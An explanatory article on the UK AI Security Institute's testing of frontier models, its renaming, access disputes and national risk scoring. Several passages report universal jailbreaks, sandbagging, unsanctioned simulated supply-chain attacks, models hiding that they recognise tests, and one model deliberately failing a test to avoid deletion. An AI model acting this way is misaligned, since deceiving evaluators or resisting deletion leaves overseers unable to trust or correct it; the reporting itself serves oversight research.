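AISI's Trends Report, published on 18 December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 advanced AI systems, mainly large language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI combined automatic question sets, longer written tasks, simulated environments, attacks by experts and experiments with human participants. It did not name models or companies in its own test results. That probably helps keep developers cooperative, but it means a hospital or bank can't use the report to choose a safer supplier.

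The AI Security Institute's first report covers what models can do in controlled tests. In the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK government officials stressed that the report is not a forecast or an assessment of real-world AI risks.

#### Chemistry and biology

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models beat the biology experts by up to 60% in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61%. They scored almost 90% higher than the experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

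This kind of knowledge could help someone misuse biology only if people without training can apply it. AISI therefore asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In other AISI studies, novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

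This is strong evidence that models make some laboratory work easier for beginners, but it doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon, which takes many more steps. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, without help. AISI has since studied specialised biological AI tools. In October 2026 it found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but further training could undo it.

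#### Safeguards

AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round the safety rules for many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. But some systems had become much harder to break. When AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second.

The improvement was uneven. The same model could have strong protections against biological misuse and weak ones elsewhere. More capable models were not reliably safer, as capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The effort a company had put into its defences mattered more.

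Expert hours may also now be a poor measure of safety, because in February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

#### Autonomy and loss of control

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Across 11 tests of skills needed for self-replication, the best result rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The tests were simplified, so AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

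AISI also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models could sandbag when told to. AISI ran an automated search of more than 2,700 test records and found no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging unprompted, though it acknowledged that its monitors might have missed some cases.

The government's more reassuring press release stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That was out of date within eight months, when AISI disclosed what Mythos 5 had done in the August incident. In September 2026 AISI added that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The Trends Report is still useful for its methods and for showing the direction of change, but it is no longer a reliable description of current models.

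#### Effects on people

Larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation, and training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it larger. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a separate experiment, however, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned roughly as much as people who searched the internet, and were no more likely to believe misinformation.

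A third of the 2,028 people in a representative British survey had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. Findings like these are relevant to the government's long-term analysis of chronic risks, but they aren't evidence of a sudden emergency.

### How results cross borders

Britain's closest testing partner has been the United States. In April 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and model access, and exchange staff. They then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release, and published the results in November and December that year. The cooperation continued after both institutes changed names and both countries changed governments. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint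 assessment of Kimi K3, a model that was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

AISI also has agreements with institutes or governments in Canada, France, Germany and Australia. The German and Australian agreements date from mid-2026. The one with the Australian AI Safety Institute covers good practice in testing and the exchange of research findings.

A wider group of countries cooperates through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until 2025. The new name better describes the work, which is mostly comparing methods. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members practised testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good practice.

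If two institutes test the same model in different ways, a minister who receives both results can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the model or the tests. Shared methods reduce that problem, but they don't give every member of the network access to the same models, and the network can't force developers to cooperate.

The *International AI Safety Report* reaches a wider audience. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also sits on AISI's advisory board, and AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. The report reviews the scientific evidence on AI progress and risks and records where experts disagree, whereas the Trends Report mainly presents AISI's own results. The House of Lords Library used the 2025 edition to explain loss of control to peers.

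### The loss of access in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of vetted users without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners.

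The same model was generally available as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards. AISI could have studied those safeguards by testing that version, but they would have blocked some of the hacking and biology tasks it most needed to test.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to press reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), AISI would not have access to these either. Two days later Politico reported that this was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied, while OpenAI declined to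 comment.

An American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That makes some sense, because a model that finds security flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and officials would want time to repair their own systems.

The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos Preview in the spring, unless earlier American reviews finished quickly enough for AISI to test models before release too.

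On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times published a Reuters report on the reversal the next day, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies had not yet commented. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri treated access as restored and put the interruption at 17 days.

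They counted from Politico's report. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since its release on 1 September, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days. Defenders have four to seven months to prepare before open-weight models catch up at hacking, and 40 days is between about a fifth and a third of that time.

AISI kept working in the meantime. For example, it published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. But the episode showed that AISI also depends on the American government, which can interrupt AISI's agreements with companies without breaking any promise of its own to AISI. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Britain gained a right to test future models.

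MPs have since called for a British law that would require companies to provide models. Such a law would make it harder for developers to refuse, especially those that want to sell in Britain. It would be less effective if the US government told an American company not to comply, and testers would still need the company's engineers to help with unreleased versions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead think AISI should rely less on early access, and do more to support British testing companies and to research problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents.

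### Whether the findings feed the national assessment

AISI and ministers often describe the institute's work as evidence for government decisions. The public documents do not establish that this evidence goes into the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

The closest statement is in AISI's research agenda, which says that its cyber team develops ways of relating test results to real-world risks "so they can be used in risk assessments". The passage does not mention the NSRA, and "risk assessments" could equally refer to those done by developers or to the AI risk register that the technology ministry used to keep.

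In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the UK government said that the report would inform policy decisions and that AISI's findings feed into its regular work with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. The factsheet does not mention the NSRA or the National Risk Register.

The findings could still reach the NSRA indirectly. The National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office work with AISI, and their officials could use a test result when they help to revise an entry, without any public record of its source. This seems likely for hacking, where the working relationship is closest. It is less likely for loss of control, since no department on the published list is responsible for that risk.

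No public source appears to show that an AISI result has changed a likelihood or impact score in the NSRA, that AISI staff sit on its expert review panels, or that anyone must send the panels new AISI results when an entry comes up for review. Secrecy could explain the lack of public evidence. But the government publishes a guide to its method and describes the kinds of experts it consults, so it could say whether AISI contributes without revealing classified ratings.

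## The 2025 change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced closer work with the Home Office and the defence and security agencies. AISI stopped working on bias and discrimination, but its work on loss of control grew. Some critics thought the institute was abandoning the social harms of AI, and at least one journalist mistakenly thought it was abandoning loss of control as well.

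### What Kyle announced

Kyle made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. DSIT's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, would study subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

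The press release does not mention loss of control, which probably explains some of the confusion that followed. Kyle did discuss it in his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He told delegates that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that governments had to avoid it "at all costs".

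Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He had just mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier. He assured companies that the tests would not keep their products off the market. He said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public. AISI has since published at least one such result, its joint assessment with the Americans of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

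On 24 February, Kyle confirmed the change to Parliament in a written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In the letter, Kyle (2025) repeated that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He also told Onwurah that his department would instead deal with bias through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which covers ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy. In the statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the new name as a better reflection of the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

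The announcement came three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where 60 countries endorsed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that the British government cited national security and "global governance" as its reasons. Tech Brew (2025) reported that JD Vance, the US vice-president, had said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

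The British government also wanted economic growth, and had published a plan for AI-led growth in January. Kyle argued in Munich that businesses would only adopt AI if they could trust it. On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. The institute also tested models from Anthropic, among other companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that this work would continue.

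### How people read the change

Kyle and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, presented the new name as a more accurate label for the same work. In a video report by Brooksl, Kyle said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", and gave the institute's research on chemical, biological and radiological threats as his example. Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start.

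*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research body in London, thought the government was abandoning people whom AI was already harming. He pointed to well-established harms from bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy, which ministers had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute, and said it was unclear whether they still planned to. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported similar worries about a shift from "safety" to "national security".

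Others linked the change to US politics. Meyer, a journalist at Fortune, thought Britain was falling into line with President Trump. Politico compared the old and new versions of the institute's website and found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience", references to "unequal outcomes" had disappeared, and "public accountability" had been replaced with keeping the public "safe and secure". Tech Brew reported Politico's observation that some of the new language matched themes in Vance's speech.

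*The AI Security era has begun*, an edition of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also attributed the renaming mainly to a wish to please Trump, but welcomed the result as a refocus on catastrophic risks. It argued that combining these risks with AI ethics had made progress harder because Republicans would reject a whole package over one part of it. It also cited a Times report that Kyle intended to make developers' voluntary testing agreements compulsory. That would have mattered far more than the new name, but AISI still has no power to compel testing.

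Former institute staff tended to stress how well the new name fitted the rest of government. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, formerly the institute's senior AI risk manager, described AI safety as a national security issue that was no longer only technical. He thought the name reflected a focus on larger-scale risks. The argument for fitting in with the rest of government is reasonable whatever Kyle's motives were. The Home Office and the security agencies already handle most malicious threats, and they are more likely to use evidence from a body that works on the same problems and describes them in the same terms.

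Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubted that the new approach would be good for security. Khlaaf (2025) argued that advanced models have security flaws and that an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them. Defence organisations were preparing to use the models anyway. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give the models official approval before they were ready, and she wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

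In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy, an American group, did not object to the new name but worried that governments would study only misuse. It compared this to asking who the pilot is and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

### Bias lost its assessor

Kyle's claim about what the team had "always focussed on" is hard to reconcile with its early work. The UK Government's 2023 founding paper for the institute included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and privacy harms among its evaluation priorities, alongside misuse and loss of control.

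The institute also ran its own bias experiments. In one early experiment (AI Safety Institute, 2024), researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers as if it were the teenager's friend, then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupation. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images and found that newer models produced better pictures but were still biased.

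This work seems to have faded well before Kyle ruled it out. In the same document, the institute planned to focus its later social research on psychological effects and on how AI changes people's beliefs. No later AISI blog post before the renaming has "bias" in its title. According to Meyer, the institute had also invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in AI for transport and emergency services. The applications were probably for its Systemic Safety Grants scheme, which announced 20 awards in April 2025, after the renaming.

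The replacements that Kyle offered Onwurah were weak. The Fairness Innovation Challenge had provided just over £465,000 since 2023 and funded four projects, in higher education, finance, healthcare and recruitment, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). DSIT reported that the challenge ended in March 2025, which was about a month after Kyle cited it. The projects developed ways to find or reduce bias in particular settings, such as software that screens job applications, and none was tasked with testing each new frontier model.

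DSIT had also just split up the team that specialised in these questions, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, formerly the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The institute's founding paper had named the centre as a source of expertise for its social evaluations. In January 2025 the unit's assurance work moved to a new AI Opportunities Unit and its work on responsible AI in the public sector moved to the Government Digital Service, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The stated aim was to put specialists closer to the people driving adoption. The split may well have helped individual projects, but it left no obvious central team to take over from AISI.

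Two regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, had supported the challenge. They can investigate organisations that may have broken data protection or equality law, which is different from testing a model before anyone uses it.

Birtwistle was right to ask who would do the work. But biased career advice is far below a catastrophic risk on the British scale for emergencies, and the change probably took very little away from the national risk assessment.

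### Loss of control got more attention

Meyer wrote on the day of the announcement that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". Hogarth contradicted this almost immediately. He said that the institute still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems", according to Transformer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.)

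Less than a month later, AISI was hiring for two teams that worked on loss of control. Its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* (March 2025) describes their work. The Control team assumes that a model might work against the people using it, and looks for safeguards that would still work if it did, such as a second model that monitors the first. The Alignment team tries to make models that do what people intend. AISI wanted both teams because it expected control methods to fail once AI became too capable for human checkers to follow.

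AISI also announced plans to do and fund more research on solutions, having spent its first year or so mainly building tests. A new Challenge Fund offered academics and non-profit organisations up to £200,000 each.

AISI's research agenda of May 2025 gave more space to loss of control than to any other subject. The institute planned to test whether models could sabotage safety research, hide their reasoning or behave well only during testing. Its alignment team wrote at the time that no known technical safeguard was reliable for systems beyond AGI. This work suggests that the institute's aims went beyond helping the police catch fraudsters.

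In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million, which DSIT presented as a contribution to economic growth and national security. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That total includes money from companies, charities and other governments, so Britain spent less than the full amount. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round, and 60 won grants.

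AISI's blog supports the same conclusion, as all four of its posts labelled "Control" date from after the renaming. This is only a rough measure, since the blog's list of posts covers about 20 months after the change and 12 before it, and AISI may have changed its labels.

The record rules out the idea that "security" covered only threats from human attackers. It does not show that the new name caused the growth, because the institute had already announced research on loss of control in August 2024, and the subject became more urgent as models improved.

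### Crime, persuasion and the wider effects on society

Meyer also wrote that the institute was no longer watching societal risks. Apart from bias and privacy, that turned out to be wrong.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and cyber crime | Cyber crime among the founding priorities | A dedicated team with the Home Office; a method for measuring how much AI helps with three complex crimes (2026) |
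| Child sexual abuse images | Not among the founding priorities | An "emerging area" in the May 2025 agenda; AISI published its approach that December |
| Persuasion and manipulation | A founding priority; a study of whether people want AI to seem human (2024) | A study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants (2025) |
| Work | Plans to study which tasks people use AI for | A pilot study of productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit (2026) |
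| Markets and essential services | No separate programme | Part of a new "societal resilience" programme |
| Privacy | A founding priority | No research area of its own |

Kyle's announcement prominently featured work on child sexual abuse, but three months later AISI was still only exploring the subject. The delay is not a serious fault, since new teams take time to hire, but the press release overstated how far the work had progressed.

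The societal resilience programme, new in 2025, covers people relying too heavily on AI, markets becoming unstable when many AI agents interact, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Overreliance is close to the passive form of loss of control. AISI therefore kept, and in places expanded, its research on social effects that could destabilise the country, but it stopped researching whether AI treats some people worse than others.

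### Companies and Washington

AISI does not meet Khlaaf's standard of independence. It needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. The money pays for outside research rather than AISI's own tests, and in September 2026 AISI published unflattering results about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot know what AISI has chosen not to publish.

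Her concern about defence is harder to check because AISI does not publish all its research aims. None of the six risk areas in its agenda is about how Britain's own armed forces use AI, but AISI may do such work in private.

The timing suggests that Washington may have influenced the change, and the American government renamed its own institute four months later. AISI also acknowledged in its agenda that it had adjusted its research partly in response to "government and international priorities". But it expanded its research on loss of control, which was unlikely to please Vance. Politics most likely influenced the name and the decision to drop bias, and had much less effect on the rest of the research. The new name did not guarantee American cooperation, as the White House interrupted AISI's access to models in September 2026.

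### Who the findings reach

In 2023 the UK Government expected the institute to send up-to-date information to the Central AI Risk Function, which kept the AI risk register. The 2025 announcement added a direct link to the Home Office, which was an improvement for some risks. For example, if AISI finds that a model gives useful help to terrorists, it can now take the result to the department that leads the government's work on most terrorist attacks.

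AISI's links with the intelligence agencies predated the 2025 change. They became closer later that year, when Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. Beaumont described the new remit as "clearer, more focused".

Kyle did not mention the National Security Risk Assessment or the Cabinet Office staff who run it in the speech, the letter or the statement. He strengthened AISI's connections with organisations that study attackers, but not with the officials who compare emergencies. He had called loss of control catastrophic in front of an audience of security leaders, but he did not name a department that would prepare for it.

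Security clearance can also be an obstacle. Wallich told GovInsider that the process is slow and restrictive, and can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. AISI recruits from around the world, so some of the people who understand a test best may be unable to explain it to the officials who need it. Training those officials helps a little, and a course Wallich developed with an AISI colleague has reached more than 400 civil servants.

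## How a test result becomes a national risk rating

In spring 2026 an AI model completed a practice attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts at the AI Security Institute (AISI). Officials who revise the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) need the percentage chance that a particular disaster will happen in Britain within the next two or five years. The government does not appear to have published a method for turning test results into that percentage. But it has published the scoring system, and simple arithmetic shows what such a method has to involve.

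### How officials score a risk

Officials score one written scenario for each risk, the "reasonable worst case". In older guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials asked risk owners for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on sources such as intelligence reports, accurate data and historical precedent. Without a common rule, one department might submit its best case and another its worst.

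The choice of scenario strongly affects the rating. A cyber attack that cuts off one city's power for a day is more likely than one that cuts off the whole country's for a week, so an owner who picks the milder version will rate the risk as more likely but lower in impact.

For accidents and natural hazards, the responsible department uses data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood as a percentage. Officials then convert the percentage into a score from 1 to 5, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. They use the same scale for deliberate attacks, but assess the likelihood over two years instead of five. The UK Government's 2026 guide gives these levels for likelihood and impact.

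| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The most severe consequences drive the impact score, so a cyber attack that kills nobody can still score highly if it stops essential services.

Each boundary on the likelihood scale is five times the one below it. This spacing is useful for comparing floods with nuclear accidents, but it makes the scale insensitive to moderate changes. A risk can become four times as likely and keep its score, although a rise from 4.9% to 5.1% would change the score because it crosses the 5% boundary.

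### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose officials are rating a scenario in which attackers use AI to break into an energy company and cause a long regional power cut. They expect four serious attempts in two years, each with a 0.5% chance of success. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of successful attacks, λ (the Greek letter lambda):

λ = expected attempts × chance of success = 4 × 0.005 = 0.02

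If the attempts are independent, the likelihood of at least one success is 1 − exp(−λ), where exp(−λ) is the chance that none succeeds. This likelihood is about 2%, which scores 3.

Suppose a new AI model raises the chance of success to 2%. With still only four attempts, λ becomes 0.08 and the likelihood about 7.7%, which moves the scenario up to a score of 4. The score rises to 4 once the chance of success passes about 1.3%.

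A rise in the number of attempts can have the same effect, as the table shows.

| Attempts in two years | Likelihood at 0.5% success | Likelihood at 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% (score 2) | 2.0% (score 3) |
| 4 | 2.0% (score 3) | 7.7% (score 4) |
| 11 | 5.4% (score 4) | 19.7% (score 4) |
| 40 | 18.1% (score 4) | 55.1% (score 5) |

If officials know only that there will be between 1 and 40 attempts, the score could be anything from 2 to 5. Even a perfect measurement of the AI model would not narrow that range much.

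The formula also assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for AI. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, several attacks may succeed together, and if the software's maker fixes the flaw, they may all fail. For the same average number of successes, this clustering makes at least one success less likely than the formula predicts. It also makes several successes at once more likely, which could raise the impact score.

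### Which inputs AISI can measure

The "chance of success" is the chance that the attackers get a capable model to cooperate, enter the network, finish the attack before anyone stops them, and do enough damage to match the scenario. AISI can measure some of this directly.

| Input | Best placed to estimate it | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can complete the attack on a practice network | AISI | Repeated test runs |
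| How long safeguards delay an expert | AISI | Staff who try to break the safeguards |
| How soon open-weight models catch up | AISI | The same tests on open and closed models |
| Who wants to attack, and how often they will try | Intelligence agencies | Secret reporting, past attacks |
| Whether those groups can use AI well | Intelligence agencies | Secret reporting, seized or observed tools |
| Whether real defenders would stop the attack | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lead department, companies | Inspections, exercises, past incidents |
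| How much damage would follow | Lead department | Engineering and economic models |

The agencies publish a little about attackers, using graded terms for likelihood. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI hacking tools would give more states and other groups the ability to break into systems. Officials can use this to judge the direction of change, but they still need to know how many of those groups would attack a British power network in the next two years.

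The four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open-weight models also affects the number of potential attackers. If the lag holds, any hacking skill that a closed model gains in the first 17 months of a two-year assessment period will be freely available before the period ends. Officials would therefore undercount attackers if they included only the groups with access to the best closed models today.

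Outsiders can't check the secret inputs or work them out from the final score. In the worked example, four attempts with a 2% chance of success each and sixteen with a 0.5% chance each both give a likelihood of 7.7%, so a reader of the public register would see the same score. But the first case might call for stronger controls on AI models, and the second for more police and intelligence work against the attackers.

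### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI has measured how long a hacking task can be before models stop completing it reliably. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the method. Each task is a self-contained challenge, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. To determine how long each task takes, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others.

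AISI then gave each model up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. It calculated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

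In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other researchers found similar rates. The evaluator METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so its figure isn't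 directly comparable.

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for a national emergency. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not measure the upper limit of its ability.

#### The effect of the token limit

*More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July, showed that the token limit had hidden a lot of ability. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress also looked faster. The trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper. The Decoder estimated that their time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, instead of every 67 to 91.

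The higher limit is more realistic for a risk rating, because a state or a rich criminal group would not stop at 2.5 million tokens, and the price of a token tends to fall. AISI still had good reasons to use the low limit. It made models from different years comparable, and without it the newest ones succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

#### Attacks on whole networks

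AISI tests models on simulated networks it calls "cyber ranges". The attack on one of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network was small and undefended, and the models started with access to it.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results from a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours.

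Zero Energy gives better evidence about real attacks than the earlier ranges did, because the models had to find weaknesses themselves. In a range with a planted weakness, a model might succeed only because someone put a weakness there to find. But Zero Energy still had no human defence team, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. AISI described its results as a floor for what the models can do. That is right for ability in a simulated network, but the models could do worse against a real company with people watching.

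### What the trend would change in a rating

Doubling the time horizon does not double the likelihood of a disaster. Models that can reliably handle only two-hour tasks will usually fail at an attack that would take an expert 20 hours. Their chance of completing it rises steeply as the time horizon approaches 20 hours, then levels off. After that, defenders and safeguards matter more than further gains in ability.

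Officials would therefore want to know when models will be able to complete a 20-hour attack. Tests measured the same models at two hours with a lower token limit and at 14 hours with a higher one. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, models would reach 20 hours in almost 16 months from the first figure, or about ten weeks from the second. An official who relied on the lower limit would have expected a 20-hour attack to be out of reach until the second half of 2027, even though Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones more often than not.

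A large jump in a test result may leave the score unchanged. If a model's success rate on a practice network rises from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 and nothing else changes, the chance of success in the worked example rises from 0.5% to 1%. The likelihood then rises from 2% to 3.9%, which still scores 3.

The general entry for cyber attacks already appears to be in the 5–25% likelihood band, with a moderate impact. If the true likelihood was 6%, attacks could become four times as likely to succeed and the entry would get the same score, because the likelihood would rise only to about 22%. An unchanged rating in the next edition would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made little difference.

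AI may affect the choice of scenario more than its likelihood rating. Some of the new cyber scenarios in the 2026 register could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. If one attacker with AI can do the work of a large team, simultaneous attacks on several water companies become more plausible. Officials might then have to write a higher-impact scenario instead of raising the likelihood of the old one.

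The trend also strengthens the case for more frequent reviews. The last two public registers came out 11 months apart, and a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about fivefold in that time. Officials can revise individual entries in the classified NSRA without waiting for a new edition. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That warning is likely to prompt a review of the government's own cyber entries.

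### When a test gives the wrong answer

A test score can be too high if the model cheats, or too low if the token limit is too strict or the model deliberately underperforms. Officials who receive only a percentage can't tell which error is larger, so they also need to know how AISI ran the test and what its staff found when they read the test records.

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on a model to say it is being tested would therefore miss most cases.

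IAPS also described a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters less for hacking than for loss of control. If a model recognises a hacking test and tries its best anyway, AISI still learns what it can do. A loss-of-control test is often meant to show whether the model will behave well when it thinks the consequences are real. If the model recognises the test, good behaviour is poor evidence of that but bad behaviour is still informative, so such tests are much better at raising concern than at removing it.

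Sometimes there is no new test result. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the August 2026 incident. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October, after introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing its test design, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but it would have left officials with less new evidence while models were improving quickly.

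### Loss of control has no base rate

No country has had a national emergency caused by loss of control, and that absence tells planners surprisingly little.

Suppose that capable AI agents have been in use for three years without such an emergency. If emergencies happened once a year on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of three quiet years (exp(−3) ≈ 0.05), and the likelihood of at least one in the next five years would be more than 99%. A rate of one in 10,000 years fits the record even better and gives a five-year likelihood of 0.05%, so the record alone is compatible with every score from 1 to 5.

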